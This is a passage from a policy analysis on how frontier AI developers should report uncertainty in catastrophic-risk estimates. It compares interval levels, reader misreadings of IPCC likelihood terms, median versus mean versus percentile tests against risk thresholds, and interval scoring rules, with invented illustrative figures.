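The calculation also holds only if the questions are independent. If 25 forasts all depend on how capable next year's models are, one surprise could put most of the outcomes outside their intervals, and the examiner would learn little more than from a single forecast. An examiner also cannot test a catastrophe figure directly, because its true value rarely becomes known. The examiner has to use intermediate quantities, such as the number of ransomware attacks, the average damage per attack, the next model's score on a dangerous-capability test, or the result of a trial that measures how much a model helps novices. A developer that published ten separate intervals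 of this kind each year would have a usable record in under three years. That record would cover only the intermediate quantities, and estimating the final risk from them would still require judgement.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

Even a well-estimated interval can mislead readers who misunderstand its label. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probabilities they thought the authors had in mind. Their answers were closer to 50% than the official definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean less probable than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean more probable. Printing the numbers beside the terms brought people's answers closer to the definitions.

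IPCC authors also have trouble with the terms. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts contributing to the Sixth Assessment Report and its special reports. Although 346 experts opened the survey, many skipped questions. Respondents gave the probability ranges they thought best represented "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence.

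| Phrase | Answers within the IPCC's definition |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Each expert answered eight such questions, half of them about whole sentences from IPCC reports. Among the 111 who identified with a single discipline, 29% gave no answer that agreed with the guidance. The scoring is a little strict, because an expert who answered "60% to 80%" for "likely" would be marked wrong for going slightly below 66%.

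The drop between high and medium confidence matters more for AI reporting. The confidence grade isn't supposed to change what "likely" means, but the experts moved both ends of their ranges towards 50% when they saw "medium confidence". A developer that wrote "likely between 0.1% and 1% (medium confidence)" to be careful about its evidence might therefore lead readers to think it considered the range less probable. A number leaves less room for this misreading, and even specialists benefit from seeing one. Kause and colleagues recommend printing the numbers with the words, but their own example, "very likely (66–100%)", uses the IPCC's range for "likely".

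### What readers infer from a numerical interval

Readers given a numerical range may still misjudge how probability is spread inside and around it. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) gave 194 university students the average yearly rainfall of invented towns, along with an interval at the 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% level. All the intervals described the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches. Each student saw all four levels and quickly judged the chance that next year's rain would fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answer for 6 inches is 68%.

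| Interval shown | Average answer for "within 6 inches" | Students whose answers best fitted a flat distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (± 5 inches) | 67% | 16% |
| 75% (± 7 inches) | 68% | 25% |
| 90% (± 10 inches) | 62% | 44% |
| 95% (± 12 inches) | 58% | 48% |

Students who saw the wider intervals tended to spread the probability too evenly, as if values near the ends were about as likely as values in the middle. Those with the highest scores on a mathematics test did this too, and the gap between moderate and high levels was about twice as large for them as for the rest. The calculations in the previous section favoured publishing a wide interval and letting readers infer narrower ones from it. Readers apparently do this badly by intuition, so a developer that publishes a 90% interval would do well to add a median or a second, narrower interval.

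It is uncertain how far this applies to AI risk. Rainfall is familiar and roughly symmetrical, and students who saw the 60% interval could extrapolate beyond it fairly well because the distribution had normal tails. A risk uncertain by factors of ten has a long upper tail that is hard to infer from the middle of the distribution. Rinne and Mazzocco also tested how people estimate the chance of a value near the average, whereas a regulator mostly wants to know the chance of one far above it.

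In the discussion of Gelman's proposal, Carpenter pointed out that readers used to 95% intervals will take a 50% interval for one. For AI risk figures this may be the more dangerous mistake, because those readers would put the chance of a risk above the upper end at one in forty instead of one in four. Readers who take a 95% interval for a 50% one will worry too much, which may be expensive but is easier to correct. Jonathan Gilligan, replying to Gelman, said he plots a 66% and a 95% interval on the same line, one inside the other, which makes both mistakes harder to make.

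## What a reporting rule for AI developers would have to fix

A regulator who receives a developer's risk figure will usually want to compare it with a limit. The interval's level determines what its two ends mean, but not which number the regulator should compare with the limit. The median, the mean and the 95th percentile of the same distribution can easily fall on different sides of that limit.

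### Median, mean or 95th percentile

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an early account of such limits for AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define a risk threshold as a limit on estimated risk, stated as a probability and a severity. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide a release alone, so companies should mainly use risk thresholds to work out which model capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely on limits on those capabilities. They handle uncertainty by making the threshold stricter when a mistake would be serious and irreversible. A developer whose risk estimate is a distribution must still choose one number from it to compare with the threshold.

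Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, offer two tests for how much a model increases a danger. Either the mean increase must be below the threshold, or the upper end of the confidence interval must be. They say the choice depends on the statistical approach and the design of the assessment, and they set no level for the interval. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend more work with a larger sample. A larger sample would reduce sampling error in an experiment, but it would do little to reduce uncertainty about how many people will attempt an attack.

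*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls for thresholds based on measurable probabilities and connected to harms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of the simplest kind of comparison, in which a system with a risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because the limit is 0.25. If 0.18 were the median of a lognormal distribution, the mean would be below 0.25 only if the error factor was less than about 3.8, and a reader can't check that from the score alone.

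The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. On a log scale, the mean is therefore σ²/2 above the median, which is σ/2 standard deviations. This puts it at the percentile Φ(σ/2), where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. The top of a central 50% interval is only 0.674 standard deviations above the median, so the mean is above that interval once σ exceeds 1.35, an error factor of about 9.

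Suppose the limit is 0.5% per year. The four developers who each reported "0.1% to 1% per year" all have a median of 0.32%.

| Level the developer means | Mean | Percentile of the mean | 95th percentile | Probability that the risk exceeds 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.36% | 80th | 5.2% | 39% |
| 66% | 0.66% | 73rd | 2.3% | 35% |
| 90% | 0.40% | 64th | 1.0% | 26% |
| 95% | 0.38% | 62nd | 0.83% | 22% |

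All four pass if the regulator compares the median and fail if it compares the 95th percentile. If it compares the mean, the first two fail and the last two pass, so the verdict depends on a level that none of them stated.

The median is the weakest of the three tests because it doesn't reflect uncertainty. A developer that was unsure by a factor of a thousand would pass as easily as a nearly certain one with the same median.

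The 95th percentile allows for uncertainty but doesn't reflect how high the risk could be above that point. Suppose an assessor gives a 4% probability to a yearly risk of 50%, and otherwise puts the risk at 0.01%. The 95th percentile is 0.01%, far below the limit, while the mean is 2%, four times the limit. This model would pass a limit on the 95th percentile, though few regulators would want to approve it.

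The mean depends on the whole tail, which is the part of the distribution assessors know least well. The third developer's mean of 0.40% assumes a lognormal distribution. If the distribution is instead Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom on the log scale, and we count any value above 100% as 100%, the mean is 0.54% and the developer fails, even though the 5th and 95th percentiles are still 0.1% and 1%. If experts gave only those percentiles and a median, their answers would not show which distribution is right.

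On balance, the mean seems the better main test, and the US nuclear regulator uses it that way when a plant's owner proposes a change to its licence. An upper percentile is a useful second test if the regulator sets the limit carefully. The 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is at most about 3.9 times its mean (the exact ratio is exp(1.645σ − σ²/2)). If a developer's distribution is lognormal with a mean below 0.5%, its 95th percentile is therefore below 2%, so a second limit of 2% would affect only distributions of other shapes. A limit of 1% or 1.5% would also affect some lognormal ones.

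The rule should also specify where it allows for uncertainty. If a regulator follows Koessler and colleagues and halves its limit to leave a margin of safety, then compares the 95th percentile with the halved limit, it counts the same uncertainty twice. For a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 15, this is nearly eight times as strict as comparing the mean with the original limit, a degree of caution that a regulator might want but should choose knowingly.

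### The event, the period and the baseline

Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Current safety frameworks can fall far short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 0% on both criteria for a quantitative risk tolerance because the provider's framework referred only to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks".

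A reporting rule would first have to fix the event, including how severe it must be, because stricter limits usually apply to worse accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear rules, which allow a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths but only 1 in 10 million for one with 100 deaths. An AI developer that reports the chance of "a serious incident" doesn't give a regulator enough information to choose between two such limits.

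The rule also has to specify which routes to the event must be added together. Otherwise a developer with a total risk of 1.2% could split it into three scenarios of 0.4%, each under a 0.5% limit. US launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the overall limit about the same.

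The period a figure covers matters because a yearly chance of 0.4% is about 4% over a decade. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business cycle, but point out that a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon. A one-year figure could then leave out most of the harm that a model eventually contributes to. A rule could require a second figure for a longer period, or count attempts that begin within the year even if the harm comes later. Koessler and colleagues also think the geographic scope may have to be the whole world, since developers sell their services globally.

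A developer also needs a baseline for dangers that exist without AI. Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk that the model causes. They note that a relative figure would mislead, because a 5% increase in heart-attack deaths means far more people than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks. It is less clear whether the baseline should be a world without AI or one with the models already on sale. Raman and colleagues warn that comparing each model with existing ones could let the total risk keep growing. If ten successive releases each added 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk, each would stay under a 0.5-point limit, but together they would add four points.

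### What to state about the range

The closest precedent for a reporting rule is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of an AI model's dangerous chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop it (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Under STREAM, developers should report a measure of uncertainty with every test score and state the level of any confidence interval. For full credit, they must also say how many times they ran the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three developers' reports from spring 2025, which predate it.

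STREAM lets developers choose the level, and it covers test scores rather than estimates of harm. Its sample text also shows why stating the level isn't enough. In one passage, an invented model has a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. In another, the same model's best run scores 68.8%, which is well outside the interval because the interval describes the mean across runs. A reader who took the interval as the range of what the model can do would miss the score that matters most for safety.

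A rule for risk figures should require developers to say whether a range represents one assessor's uncertainty, a distribution pooled from several assessors, disagreement between best estimates, or sampling error. Only the first two can support a statement about the probability that the risk is above a limit.

The rule should name the percentile at each end of the range instead of just requiring "a 90% range", because two developers with identical distributions could otherwise report different upper ends. A score also can't reward honest ranges unless the percentiles are named.

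Developers should report both the median and the mean, and label each, because "best estimate" could refer to either. Reporting both also lets readers check the distribution's shape, as the four numbers in NUREG-1150 do. Developers should also name the curve they used above the highest percentile their experts judged, because that curve can determine whether the mean is below the limit.

The entry also needs to list what the range leaves out, such as doubts about the risk model and missing routes to harm. Some of these details could help attackers. Under STREAM's procedure for such details, the developer leaves them out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The same procedure could cover attack scenarios in a risk estimate.

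The number of digits reported can change whether a risk figure appears to meet a limit. A mean of 0.53% rounded to one significant digit is 0.5%, which appears to meet a limit of 0.5%. A third digit would usually be meaningless. If a developer calculates a mean of 0.53% from 10,000 random draws of a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, the standard error from sampling alone is about 0.013 percentage points. Two significant digits are about right, and the developer should compare the figure with the limit before rounding it.

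### Two entries for the same estimate

The following entries are illustrations, and the estimate behind them is invented. A developer's pooled distribution for the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack is lognormal, with a median of 0.2% and an error factor of 10. The limit is 0.5%. A non-conforming entry might read:

> We estimate the risk of a major cyber incident at 0.2%, with a range of 0.08% to 0.5%. This is within our tolerance of 0.5%.

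A conforming entry for the same estimate could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | At least one cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage and would not have done so without this model |
| Routes counted | All misuse by outside attackers, combined |
| Period and place | Attacks that begin within 12 months of release, anywhere in the world |
| Baseline | The same 12 months without this model, but with all other models on sale at its release |
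| Median | 0.20% |
| Mean | 0.53% |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.020% and 2.0% |
| 25th and 75th percentiles | 0.078% and 0.51% |
| Kind of range | Credible interval from the pooled distributions of eight experts |
| Curve above the 95th percentile | Lognormal; the experts did not judge this part |
| Left out | Theft of the model's weights; errors in the list of attack steps |
| Comparison with the limit | The mean is above 0.50%, so the model fails |
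| Revise when | The developer improves the model's cyber abilities, or attackers use a route the estimate leaves out |

Every number in the first entry is correct, apart from rounding. The developer gave the median and the central 50% interval, and the top of that interval rounds to the limit of 0.5%. A regulator could easily read 0.5% as the highest the risk could be, although the developer's own distribution gives about a one-in-four probability that the risk is higher.

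The last row is based on a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues, where participants generally agreed that developers should update risk models when the evidence changes, such as when a much more capable model comes out, and not only on fixed dates. Jackson and colleagues also expect thresholds set in advance to need simpler, more repeatable risk models than exploratory research does. A rule with this many items would add to the need for simple, repeatable models, since a developer would have to fill in every row again after each change.

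### Requiring 66%, 90% or 95%

The table compares three possible levels for the required interval, using the same invented estimate. Its last row repeats the previous section's calculation for an assessor whose ranges are only 63% as wide as they should be.

| | 66% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.053% to 0.76% | 0.020% to 2.0% | 0.013% to 3.1% |
| Probability above the upper end | 17% | 5% | 2.5% |
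| Error factor at which a lognormal mean leaves the range | 23 | 220 | 630 |
| Scored questions needed to catch the overconfident assessor | 37 | 25 | 25 |

A 66% interval requires the least judgment from the assessor, which is its main advantage when there are serious doubts about the risk model. However, its upper end gives little information about the tail. In this example the upper end is 0.76%, although the developer gives a 5% probability to risks above 2%. Detecting an overconfident assessor also takes about 50% more scored questions.

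A 95% interval shows more of the tail, but if the experts estimated only the 5th and 95th percentiles, its upper end depends on the analyst's choice of curve. A lognormal curve puts the upper end at 3.1%, and the heavier-tailed Student's *t* puts it at 4.5%. Asking the experts for the 97.5th percentile directly would avoid that choice, but people tend to estimate extreme percentiles least accurately. A 95% interval also doesn't make overconfidence easier to detect.

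That makes 90% the best default of the three. The rule would still need an exception for risks where nobody can defend a 5th and a 95th percentile, as the IPCC found with ice sheets. Developers could abuse this exception to avoid reporting an unwelcome tail. But an assessor who can't defend a 95th percentile can't defend a mean either, so a developer that uses the exception should not be able to claim it has met the limit. The regulator could then use capability limits instead, which Koessler and colleagues prefer for now.

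### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Mislabelling an interval is another way to produce them. The second developer, whose range is a 66% interval, fails the 0.5% limit with a mean of 0.66%. If it relabelled the same range as a 90% interval, its mean would be 0.40% and it would pass, and nobody could prove from the report that the label was wrong.

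If the rule requires disclosure but sets no limit, developers may instead be tempted to report overly wide intervals. A developer that reports "0.01% to 10%" is unlikely ever to be proved wrong. Requiring developers to report the mean discourages this, because widening the interval around the same median raises the mean. An estimate with a median of 0.32% and a 90% interval of 0.1% to 1% has a mean of 0.40%. Widening the interval to 0.01% to 10% raises the mean to about 2.4%, even after counting values above 100% as 100%.

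A regulator can also score the developer's ranges for quantities that can later be observed, such as the number of attacks. Counting how many ranges contain the result is a poor method, because a developer could make its ranges contain the result exactly 90% of the time by giving very wide ranges for nine questions out of ten and a hopeless one for the tenth. Counts can also mislead when nobody is gaming them. Bracher and colleagues compared the one-week-ahead 80% intervals of two flu models over the 2016/17 season. One model's intervals contained 88% of the results and the other's contained 100%. The second model was further from the 80% target but had the better score, because its intervals contained every result and were about as narrow as the first model's.

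Epidemic forecasters use an interval score that penalizes both width and misses, so lower is better. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by one unit adds one point for width and removes 20 points if the result is above the range. This improves a developer's expected score if it thinks the chance of such a result is more than 1 in 20, so the best upper end is its own 95th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is its 5th percentile.

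Suppose the developer's forecast for security incidents next year is a normal distribution with a mean of about 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The table shows the developer's expected score for each of three possible reports.

| Reported "90%" range | Probability of containing the result | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 84 to 116 (half the honest width) | 59% | 125 |
| 67 to 133 (honest) | 90% | 83 |
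| 34 to 166 (double the honest width) | 99.9% | 132 |

A regulator can score reported ranges properly only if the rule fixes the percentiles. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that no scoring formula can reliably reward honest answers when the request is for any range with 90% probability. Many ranges would be correct, such as the 1st to the 91st percentile or the 5th to the 95th, and no formula gives all of them the best score and every other range a worse one. The paper shows that requests for the shortest 90% range have the same problem in most practical cases. A regulator who asked for bounds the way Kauk asked language models for theirs, or who accepted the IPCC's "at least 66%", could not score the answers properly.

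For quantities that vary by factors of ten, the regulator should score the logarithms, because otherwise a few large numbers would dominate the average. The score still rewards honesty, because the 95th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 95th percentile. The same is not true of the mean, so it would need a separate score on the ordinary scale. Bracher and colleagues also split their score into width, penalties for forecasting too high and penalties for forecasting too low. This split would reveal a developer whose results kept landing above its ranges, even if its total score was average.

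The regulator could use this record to adjust the figures it can't score. Suppose the third developer's ranges for observable quantities are only 63% as wide on the log scale as they should have been. Correcting its catastrophe range by the same factor would raise the mean from 0.40% to 0.59%, above the limit. This adjustment assumes that the developer is as overconfident about catastrophes as about ordinary attacks. Nobody can check that, but assuming no overconfidence would be harder to defend.

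Scoring is also a weaker incentive when the developer has something larger at stake. The calculation above assumes that the developer cares only about its score, but a company that needs a low risk estimate to release a profitable model might accept a bad score. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors, and that each step of an attack go to a different assessor. Someone who estimates only how likely a group is to obtain a pathogen can't easily tell what answer would bring the total below the limit.
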